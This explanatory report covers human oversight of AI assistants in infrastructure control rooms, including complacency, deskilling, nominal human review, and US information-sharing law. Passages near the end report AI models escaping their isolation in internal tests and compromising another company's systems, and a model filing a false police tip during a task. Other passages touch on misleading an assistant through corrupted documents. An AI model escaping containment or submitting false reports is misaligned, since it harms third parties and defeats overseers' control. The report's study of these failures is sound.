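People pay less attention to a machine that behaves consistently. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it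 missed. They caught roughly a third of them, while people with the changing system caught roughly four-fifths.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Complacency therefore looks partly like a sensible way to divide attention, because busy people look away from whatever seems to be working. An infrastructure operator that installs an AI assistant and then gives the same staff a second desk to watch creates the conditions in which Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency.

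The experiment's general finding applies to infrastructure, but its figures do not. Even the more reliable automation in the experiment missed about one malfunction in eight, whereas a control-room tool might make a serious error once a year. People are probably worse at watching for errors that rare, but a half-hour session can't measure how well they do it.

### False alarms and mental load

Staff stop paying attention to warnings when they get too many. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can add to staff's mental load, distract them and lead to further human error.

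Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose a model checks 10,000 sensor readings a day, one of which shows a real fault. If the model always catches the fault and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy readings, it produces about 100 false alarms for each real one, and someone who ignored every alarm would be right 99% of the time. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms for each real one, which staff might tolerate. An advertised accuracy of 99% does not show this ratio, so CISA and its partners ask infrastructure operators to find out how the number of false alarms a system produces compares with the number of true ones.

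An AI tool that ranks alarms, like EPRI's, is meant to relieve this load, at the price of making staff depend on the ranking.

Checking an AI system adds to the staff's work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer aid, because people still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

### Losing track of the process

Bainbridge noted that staff who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. People who suddenly take over from a machine have had no such time, so they must act on very little information. They lack what psychologists call *situation awareness*, an up-to-date grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

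Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a tank has a slow leak, an automatic controller opens the inlet a little further and the level stays normal. The staff see a steady reading until the inlet is fully open and the level starts to fall, and by then they may have little time to respond.

The broadest evidence on this comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments in several fields, which ranked systems by how much of the work they automated. More automation went with better performance in normal running (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over by hand (−0.34), and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29). Researchers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", from the idea that taller trees fall harder, and Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues use the name in *Absence of DOA Effect But No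 Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

The harm in the meta-analysis was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. An AI assistant that recommends an action has already made such a choice, even if its vendor describes it as "advisory only". A tool that suggests which breaker to open is therefore riskier than one that groups related alarms.

Some individual experiments show the same pattern. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that, in a laboratory control task, people benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but not doing this step themselves made them recover less well when the machine failed. Tao (2021) tested computerised emergency procedures for a nuclear plant and found that high automation improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness.

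The main challenge also comes from the nuclear industry. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning describe an experiment in which expert staff did realistic tasks in a simulator of a full nuclear plant. The predicted trade-off did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they doubt that laboratory averages can predict performance in a real plant. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the trade-off.

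The nuclear simulator is much closer to a real control room than the setups in most of the 18 experiments, so its result deserves weight. But trained crews are few and expensive, which keeps experiments small, and a small experiment can easily miss a moderate effect. Loss of awareness is probably a real problem in control rooms, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how large it is.

### Losing the skill

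The best recent evidence that experts lose skill through using AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths in the bowel during examinations. The doctors used the tool for some patients but not others, and the study looked only at examinations done without it. In these examinations, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

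That is a large drop in a few months for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations. But the study was observational, so the tool may not have caused all of the drop, or any of it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have lost a habit of searching the screen rather than an ability, in which case they might recover it quickly.

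Skill loss could be a bigger or smaller problem for control-room staff than for these doctors, because their work differs. The doctors kept doing examinations by hand throughout, while staff at a highly automated plant might go years without controlling it by hand, which suggests that their skills would fade more. But control-room staff also work in teams, with written procedures and engineers on call, which could make any loss of skill less serious.

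The loss of skill may also take a generation to show. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. An AI system could likewise look safe for as long as the veterans stay. Many plants may now depend on veterans in this way, given how many practitioners in the SANS survey feared losing one or two of them.

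### Decisions too fast to check

Some decisions must be made faster than a person can act. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give the example of balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds. Thapa and colleagues call this problem the "speed-oversight gap." They add that faults that once spread over hours, giving staff time to respond, may spread at the speed of software once AI systems link parts of the infrastructure.

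Bainbridge argued that when failures can develop within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. When failures develop slightly more slowly, staff can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until they can do it without having to think.

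A high volume of recommendations can have the same effect as speed. If an AI assistant makes 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, a person who does nothing but check them has 2.4 minutes for each. That person could study any one of them properly, but not all 200.

### When a better AI makes nobody safer

An improvement in the AI can therefore be lost if the people checking it become less watchful. Suppose an AI system makes the wrong recommendation in 1% of cases and the staff catch 90% of those errors. The vendor then supplies a version that is wrong in only 0.2% of cases. The table shows how often a wrong recommendation gets through, depending on how the staff respond to the new version.

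| AI error rate | Errors that staff catch | Errors that get through | Per 100,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 0.02% | 20 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.2% | 20% | 0.16% | 160 |

In the third row, the AI makes a fifth as many errors, but the staff miss five times as large a share of them, so the number of missed errors stays the same. If the staff caught fewer than half of the errors, the plant would be less safe than before, even with the better AI.

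This can happen even if the staff haven't become lazy, because they now see 200 errors in every 100,000 recommendations, down from 1,000, and so get less practice in recognising them. The remaining errors may also be subtler, since developers tend to start by fixing the absurd ones, which anybody would have caught.

These numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured how quickly real control-room staff become less watchful as an AI system improves, so the drop from 90% to 50% may be too pessimistic. But the example shows that an infrastructure operator cannot work out its risk from the AI's error rate alone. It also shows how failures can look more like human failures after the AI improves. The same 100 errors get through, but an investigator would find that staff missed 10% of the AI's errors before the improvement and half of them after it.

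### Oversight on paper

Human reviewers need *effective control*, meaning the ability to understand, refuse or reverse an AI system's actions in the time available. Companies often answer worries about AI errors by saying that a human approves every action. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that this can be "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer has a formal role but no practical ability to exercise independent judgement.

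Kasneci and Kasneci propose testing whether reviewers have expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection. The transmission company's night shift shows what each would mean in practice.

- **Expertise:** Could the person on shift work out a safe switching plan without the assistant?
- **Time:** Can they check the advice before the overloaded line trips, with other alarms sounding?
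- **Evidence:** Can they see the document behind the advice, and the actual state of the breakers?
- **Authority:** May they refuse the advice on their own, or must they first wake a manager?
- **Protection:** If they refuse and it turns out that the assistant was right, will the company punish them for the outage?

A reviewer who lacks any one of these five may approve bad advice. Companies may overlook protection most easily, because it doesn't appear on an organisation chart. Employees who wrongly overrule the AI have to explain themselves, but if they wrongly follow it, they can say they followed the procedure. Agreeing with the AI is then the safest choice for the employee, even when it isn't the safest for the grid.

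Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest ways to measure whether reviewers are really checking the AI's recommendations, such as the average time they spend on each case and how often they override the system. Neither figure means much alone. Staff who almost never override an AI system may be approving its recommendations without checking them, or the system may be very good. A third measure, the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch, distinguishes between these explanations because the company knows which recommendations are wrong.

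However, Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people watched more closely when the automation was less consistent, which suggests that some distrust is useful. A reasonable compromise is to plant errors in a simulator or in copies of past cases, where a missed error can't open a real breaker. The results probably overstate how well people catch errors on a real shift, since they know they are being tested.

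Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework but do not estimate how often oversight is fictional. The idea still matters for any law that requires human oversight of AI, because a company could meet the requirement on paper and gain no protection from it.

### Helping people to notice errors

CISA and its partners advise training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. If a model classifies a pump as healthy but the pump is hot and rattling, the model is probably wrong. The other evidence has to be independent, because a second screen that takes its data from the same faulty sensor as the AI won't reveal the error.

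People don't always use good evidence when they have it. The students in Skitka's experiment had perfectly reliable gauges and knew it, but still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Staff might do better if they took the reading and wrote down their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend something similar for high-stakes decisions, where people would have to justify the decision in their own words. Writing down judgements would slow the work, so it suits a few important decisions rather than 200 a shift. Staff could also start filling in the log without thinking.

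Having AI systems explain their outputs is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker. CISA and its partners encourage staff to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output, but they also call it "an open question" whether current techniques for explaining AI are adequate for operational technology. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed experiments on AI advice and concluded that explanations do not reliably correct people's tendency to trust a system too much or too little. A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and the explanation may make the wrong answer more persuasive.

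Thapa and colleagues want explanations that help staff decide whether to trust the advice, escalate it, override it or switch to a fallback. For the bad switching advice, a useful display might show that the advice came from a document added last week, that it would push a neighbouring line over its limit, and that a standard procedure is available. These facts are more useful than three paragraphs of reasoning. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes a similar, older principle called *automation transparency*: the screen should directly show the automation's responsibilities, its goals and what it is doing.

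Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Few buyers of AI will like giving up some of the performance they paid for, but doing so may be worthwhile for decisions that could black out a city.

### Keeping the ability to take over

Manual drills are the most direct remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested that staff control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where manual control would be absurd or dangerous. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast reactions requires an accurate one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general ways to work through unfamiliar problems.

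Staff need more drills as automation improves, because they get less practice handling breakdowns in their normal work. But drills cost money and take people off shift. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. An infrastructure operator that buys AI to save on labour will find that investment hard to accept. Few practitioners in the SANS survey said their plants could run by hand for long, so manual operation is an untested fallback for most of them.

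CISA and its partners want infrastructure operators to set thresholds in advance for when to stop using the AI, such as when its outputs fall below a set standard of performance or safety, and to include the steps for bypassing it in their emergency procedures. Conventional automation is often a better fallback than manual control. An older controller that opens a valve when the tank is full doesn't depend on manual skills that staff may have lost, though somebody has to maintain and test it.

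A threshold triggers automatic fallback when an AI system asks a pump to run at three times its rated speed, but it won't catch advice that is wrong and still within normal limits. The night shift's switching advice looked plausible, so a simple range check would have passed it. A separate program that calculates how each switching action would affect the rest of the grid might have stopped it, but such a program needs correct data. MISO lost the use of this kind of tool in 2003 because its model had the wrong status for one line.

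### Limiting what the AI may do

An infrastructure operator can also limit the AI's authority so that unnoticed errors do less damage. Sharma and Pursiainen describe four ways to divide the work and suggest where to use each.

| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine running, though engineers set limits beforehand | Balancing load in milliseconds |
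| Human on the loop | Supervise, and interrupt if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady running |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Restoring service after an outage |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules for escalation | Managing a major crisis |

The scheme rests on argument, not experiment, but matching the mode to the task makes more sense than applying one rule to a whole plant. Human-factors research applies most directly to the second and third modes. A person "on the loop" has the monitoring job that Bainbridge called impossible, and a person "in the loop" may approve everything. Assigning a task to either mode therefore gives little assurance of effective oversight until someone has tested the people doing it.

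CISA and its partners are stricter about language models and advise keeping them out of safety decisions. The human-factors evidence suggests that this advice should also cover a model whose recommendations staff always approve. Staff could still use a language model to summarise a shift log, but they could use one to recommend switching actions during a storm only if they were really able to refuse its recommendations.

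Limits on an AI system's actions work best when software outside the model enforces them. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend letting the AI system propose actions while a separate system, with its own rules, allows or blocks them. Thapa and colleagues favour narrow permissions and a way to undo each action. These measures have a large advantage over training because they don't rely on staff staying alert, but they work only if an engineer has foreseen which actions are dangerous.

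### When the human check makes things worse

Some engineers would object that this effort to keep people involved is misplaced, because people are often the less reliable part. They have a good case. The students with the imperfect aid did better overall than those without it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better alone, while adding the AI tended to raise performance when the person was better alone.

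Staff who check an AI system's advice can add more mistakes than they prevent. The better AI system from the earlier example is wrong 200 times in 100,000. Suppose staff catch half of those errors, which prevents 100 mistakes. If they also reject good advice once in every 500 cases and do something worse instead, they add about 200 mistakes, and the plant would be safer without the check. As AI systems improve, there are fewer errors to catch and more good advice to reject, so staff have to get better at telling good advice from bad for the check to remain worthwhile.

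This argument is strongest for fast, frequent decisions with a clear right answer, where engineers can test the automation thousands of times. It is weaker for rare and unfamiliar events, which are hard to include in tests and may resemble nothing in a model's training data. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled mostly involved ordinary tasks with known answers, and few involved anything like a storm. Sharma and Pursiainen add that people aren't dependable in a crisis either, since stress narrows attention and makes misjudgement more likely.

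*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later discussion of Bainbridge, calls human variability "an indispensable asset" without which few of the usual remedies would work. Someone who departs from a procedure may be making a mistake, or may have noticed that the procedure doesn't fit the situation. A company that eliminates such mistakes will probably also lose some of the useful departures.

The 2003 blackout offers evidence both for and against letting equipment act without human approval. Equipment that automatically cut off customers around Cleveland as the voltage fell would not have depended on FirstEnergy's staff noticing a problem. But the wider cascade began when automatic protection disconnected a line that had no short circuit, just before 16:06. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the protection responded to low voltage and heavy current as if there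 were a short circuit, and it acted much too fast for anyone to object.

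## Where does information about AI failures and threats get lost?

Control-room staff have more reason to check an AI tool if they know it has already misled someone else. That knowledge usually starts outside their company, and in the transmission company's case, engineers at another firm kept it to themselves. Companies can also dismiss the warnings they do receive, as FirstEnergy did with its neighbour's phone call in 2003.

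Warnings about AI can travel from a vendor to an infrastructure operator, from one operator to others, between operators and the government, and from a model's developer to the operators that depend on that model. Each path has its own weak points.

### What pooling is worth

Suppose an AI product has a fault that a company using it will encounter once every 50 years on average. If 50 companies use the product and share what they find, each will learn of about one case a year.

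| Companies that share | Average wait for a case | Chance of seeing one within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 2% |
| 10 | 5 years | 18% |
| 50 | 1 year | 63% |

These figures apply if cases occur at random and somebody recognises and reports every one. If staff recognise half the cases and their companies report half of those, the 50 companies will get a warning only about once every four years.

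The assumption that cases are independent may also not hold for AI products. Pumps tend to wear out one at a time, but a bad model update can reach every customer in the same week. Pooling cases then gives the other companies hours or days of notice instead of years, so a monthly bulletin would be too slow.

### Why each company still gains by staying silent

Suppose reporting a case costs a company $100,000 in legal fees, managers' time and lost reputation, and each warning saves every other company $10,000. If all 50 companies share their cases, each can expect to make one report and receive 49 over 50 years. It would spend $100,000 and save $490,000, leaving it $390,000 better off than if nobody shared.

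But a company that stays silent while the others report gains the same $490,000 and pays nothing. Staying silent saves it $100,000 whatever the others do. If all 50 companies reason this way, nobody gets any warnings.

The numbers are invented, but the real incentives to report may be even weaker. Reporting a failure hurts the company immediately, and a manager has to explain the damage. The benefit goes to other companies, which may never know which accident they avoided.

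One remedy is to give warnings only to those who contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence on cyber threats, requires its members to contribute. This works for security firms, which find new threats every day. But a utility that sees one strange AI recommendation in 50 years would almost never have anything to contribute.

### From the vendor to the infrastructure operator

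The vendor is often the first to see a pattern of failures, because it receives complaints from many customers. But it has a lot to lose by warning the others, who might demand refunds or sue. Competitors will also quote the warning in their sales pitches. CISA's voluntary guidance can't compel vendors to give such warnings, so an infrastructure operator that wants to be sure of getting them should require them in its contract.

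Warnings can also get lost when nobody is hiding anything. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and staff misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, saw that the same mistake could be disastrous elsewhere and wrote a memo urging the company to send its customers clear instructions. Colleagues raised a technical doubt about the instructions, and nobody settled it. Thirteen months after the memo, staff at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, made much the same mistake, and the reactor's core partly melted. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, described what happened to the memo in its 1979 report.

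AI can make it harder for customers to learn about faults from vendors. A vendor that bought its model from a developer may not know why the model gave bad advice, and may be unable to reproduce the error if the model answers differently each time. Protecting trade secrets also gives the vendor a reason to describe the problem vaguely. If the product runs over the internet, the vendor can fix the fault without telling anyone. The fix protects customers from further bad advice, but they won't know to check the decisions they have already made.

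### Between infrastructure operators

When a member of an ISAC sends in a warning, analysts remove the details that would identify the company and share the rest with the other members. This reduces the risk to the company's reputation, though people in a small sector may still guess its identity.

Members must also trust the ISAC not to pass their admissions to a regulator. NERC both enforces grid standards and runs the electricity sector's ISAC. It keeps the ISAC's staff separate from its enforcement staff, but a company's lawyer may still advise caution.

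Small organisations can receive warnings but may be unable to use them. Most American water systems serve fewer than 10,000 people, and many have no security specialist to work out whether a bulletin about an AI product applies to them. In September 2025, CISA ended its funding for the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local bodies, including publicly owned utilities. The centre now relies on membership fees.

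Some information-sharing arrangements deal specifically with AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The leading AI developers have also agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. Both arrangements are mainly about security and dangerous capabilities, so neither is an obvious place for a utility to report an error such as its AI assistant misreading a manual.

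### What the 2015 Act protects

In the United States, the legal basis for much of this sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. People often call it "CISA 2015", which invites confusion with the agency CISA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) sets out its main protections:

- Companies that share threat information under the act are safe from antitrust claims, so competitors can compare notes without facing accusations of collusion.
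- Nobody can successfully sue them for the monitoring and sharing that the act authorises.
- Federal and state disclosure laws do not apply to the information, so a journalist or a rival can't obtain it through a records request.

In return, companies must remove personal information before they share. Participation is voluntary.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that the act's policies had helped federal bodies and others share information. But Congress had set the act to last ten years, and it expired that September.

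The protections have since lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Each time, Congress passed a short extension. The latest, which became law on 2 September 2026, runs to 11 December, as EconoTimes reports in *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Companies may still share information during a lapse, but the act's protections don't cover newly shared information.

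### The dispute over renewal

Most members of Congress who have worked on the act seem to want to keep it, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants the renewal to include an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The dispute is largely about the past conduct of the agency CISA, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the act. Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the act to 2035, one of which would also have retroactively protected companies for what they shared during the first lapse.

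On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of CISA 2015, the information sharing law, in the annual defence bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that only the House version of the bill includes one. The groups argued that AI can find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders must share information faster too, and that their speed "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also want a straightforward extension.

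The act is in force as of 6 December 2026, but its protections will lapse for a third time unless Congress passes either the defence bill with the House's provision or another stopgap by 11 December.

It is unclear how much damage a third lapse would do. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies may share less without the protections, and that the exchange of threat information and the market for security services "may collapse". Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much so far, though the uncertainty might have put off organisations that had not yet started. Daniel is well placed to know, but his alliance's members joined in order to share information. A utility's lawyers are probably more easily discouraged, and a company's decision not to start sharing would not show up as a drop in the figures.

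### What GAO's experts say about AI

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) summarizes a meeting of experts from government, industry and academia. Several of them named fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges for people who use AI to defend computer systems. Bureaucracy Times reports that the experts called uncertainty about liability a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily. They also said that threats specific to AI are difficult to report because the 2015 Act predates generative AI.

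GAO lists 16 policy options, including better sharing of threat information and more consistent cybersecurity requirements, but does not recommend any of them. It covers AI that attacks or defends computer networks, so the experts' views apply only indirectly to models that forecast demand or rank alarms. The liability problem may well be worse for such models, because a company that admits to bad switching advice is admitting to an error that could have cut off its customers' power.

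### Between infrastructure operators and the government

Government agencies can see across sectors and have intelligence, both of which companies lack, but they often can't share that intelligence quickly because much of it is classified. In 2023, one organisation outside the federal government told GAO that the FBI had briefed it on a cyber threat about five months after the threat was first identified. A warning that late would be of little use against an AI agent that can exploit a flaw within hours.

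GAO notes that CISA and other agencies have planned ways to declassify useful details more easily. Lack of staff is another obstacle. CISA has been sending fewer alerts, and Daniel, in Roll Call, attributed the drop to lower staffing and funding. By September 2026, CISA was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies and was setting up a new structure for working with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

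Information going from companies to the government gets lost for different reasons. A company that reports a problem risks regulatory scrutiny and bad publicity, and until now it has usually had no general duty to report. Congress tried to change this in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

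The duty to report under CIRCIA can't begin until CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then aimed for September 2026. The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still there in late November, according to Bureaucracy Times. As of 6 December 2026, no company has to report anything under the law. CISA has meanwhile expanded its existing reporting form to collect more detail on attackers' techniques, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

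| | 2015 Act | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To spread signs of a threat, preferably before an attack succeeds | To tell the government about serious incidents afterwards |
| Direction | Among companies, and both ways between companies and government | From companies to government |
| Duty to share | None | Reports within 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment |
| Status on 6 December 2026 | In force until 11 December | Law passed, final rule pending |

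Companies object more to duplicate reporting than to reporting itself. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how one cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Staff would have to write these reports while trying to contain the incident. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the new CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

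On 12 November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed encouraging infrastructure operators to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that the discussion produced no new rule or protection.

### When an AI error is not an incident

Both laws were written with intruders in mind. The government's automated system for sharing under the 2015 Act handles "indicators", defined as technical signs that "an attack is imminent or is currently underway", or that a compromise may already have happened. A malicious website counts as an indicator, but an AI assistant confusing two breakers probably doesn't. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI and that its definitions don't explicitly cover operational technology.

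Under the federal definition that CIRCIA uses, an incident must put a system or its information at risk "without lawful authority". An infrastructure operator that buys, installs and connects an AI tool has authorized it to give advice. If the advice is wrong and nobody tampered with the tool, there may be no cyber incident to report, however serious the result.

The 2015 Act might protect the transmission company for sharing a document that an attacker had corrupted, but not for sharing an out-of-date manual that led to the same bad advice. When engineers first notice something odd, they don't know which of the two caused it. The information would be most useful to others at that moment, but that is also when the company's lawyers are least able to say whether the Act protects the company for sharing it.

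The gap may be narrower than this suggests. Daniel told Roll Call that one could make a good argument that existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, though he would still like Congress to update them. A weakness that lets an attacker mislead an AI assistant seems to count as a security vulnerability, which companies can share under the act. Other rules also cover the worst outcomes. Whatever the cause, US electric utilities must tell the Department of Energy about large disturbances, such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts for 15 minutes.

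A blackout caused by bad AI advice would therefore come to light, although the first report might not mention AI. A near miss probably wouldn't come to light. If someone on the night shift had refused the unsafe switching action, there would have been no blackout, and no federal reporting rule would clearly have required the company to tell anyone what it had learned, including other utilities still using the same product.

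### From the AI developer to infrastructure operators

A model's developer may see problems that no infrastructure operator could detect. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed what it believed to be the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out with minimal human intervention. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a think tank, cites this case in arguing that AI companies should join information-sharing arrangements. It points out that these companies now have abilities central to national security, including models that can find software vulnerabilities at scale.

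Developers have also published some embarrassing failures. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their isolation during internal tests in July 2026 and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Such disclosures are useful, but infrastructure operators also need more routine information. For example, a utility would want to know that the latest version of a model reads tables of breaker positions less accurately than the previous one. News outlets would be unlikely to report this, and the developer may never have tested for it.

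The developer also may not know which utilities use its model, because it sells to vendors. A warning might have to pass from the developer to the vendor, then to a system integrator and then to the infrastructure operator. If 80% of warnings get through each of these three hand-offs, about half reach the operator. Some US states now require large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but not to every company that depends on the model.

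A small case outside infrastructure shows how slow this path can be. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

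The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But the police could not tell from the form that an AI model had written it, and only Anthropic had the records that could connect the tip to the model. An infrastructure operator could be in the same position if a model made a subtle error in a maintenance record. It would depend on the developer to find the mistake and know whom to call. Anthropic did tell the police and publish an account, which is better than silence, but a delay of 81 days would be far too long if a grid were relying on the false record.

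### What aviation does about near misses

Airlines once had the same problem. On 1 December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't hear about it.

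The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, whose analysts may phone them for more detail. The analysts then remove the names, add the report to a public database and send an alert if the hazard looks urgent. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

People report partly because reporting protects them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and has had a clean record for the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. People are also more willing to report to NASA because it has no power to punish them. The FAA at first planned to collect the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body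 that could take away their licences.

A similar system for AI in infrastructure could have helped the transmission company. An engineer at the other firm would have reported the odd advice, analysts would have asked the vendor which customers had the same document, and an alert might have reached the night shift before the storm. But such a system would have to differ from aviation's in several ways.

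Staff who accept plausible but wrong advice from an AI system may never find out, especially if nothing breaks, whereas a pilot who descends too early usually does. A reporting system therefore couldn't rely only on staff to remember and report their mistakes. It would also need logs of what the AI recommended, what staff did and what happened next, and people to review those logs for errors that nobody noticed at the time.

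A system for reporting AI failures would have to protect companies as well as individuals. In aviation, the person who made the mistake can report it alone, but an engineer at a utility might need data that belongs to the employer or the vendor, and a confidentiality clause may forbid sharing it. The system would therefore also have to override contracts that forbid customers to report faults. It should not protect companies that hide serious harm or ignore a known fault, because they could then use it to avoid responsibility.

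The reports would also need more technical detail than aviation reports, because utilities using the same assistant may differ more than aircraft of the same type. Each report should record the model version and the documents and permissions the assistant had. A report that says only "the assistant gave a bad recommendation" would be of little help to other utilities.

Publishing that detail creates a danger that aviation mostly avoids. An attacker can't do much with a report that pilots misread a chart, but could use a precise account of how to mislead a grid operator's AI assistant. Analysts would have to send such reports to affected companies first and publish a less specific version after the vendor had fixed the fault. Until then, any customer missing from the vendor's records would go unwarned.

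Even a good voluntary reporting system would not show how often AI fails. A rise in reports could mean more errors or more honest reporting, and NASA warns against using its own database of aviation safety reports to calculate rates. NASA also cannot make anyone act on what it learns. It can send an alert, but the FAA, the airline or the manufacturer decides whether to pay for the remedy.

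## Why do organisations and regulators leave known weaknesses in place?

A warning helps only if someone who can fix the problem decides to. Many organisations learn of a weakness and leave it unfixed for years. CISA documented one such case in November 2024.

### A weakness that management accepted

A critical infrastructure organisation in the United States asked CISA to test its defences with a red team, a group authorised to act as an adversary. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, one of the organisation's web servers ran outdated software. The security staff had told management about the risk, and management had accepted it.

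The security staff then started a programme that invited outsiders to report flaws, and a participant broke in through the same weakness. The break-in persuaded management to support a fix. The staff put a filter in front of the server but set it only to monitor traffic, so it blocked nothing. They did not properly check whether the fix worked. CISA's team later broke in through the same server and reached sensitive business systems, but found no way into the operational technology network.

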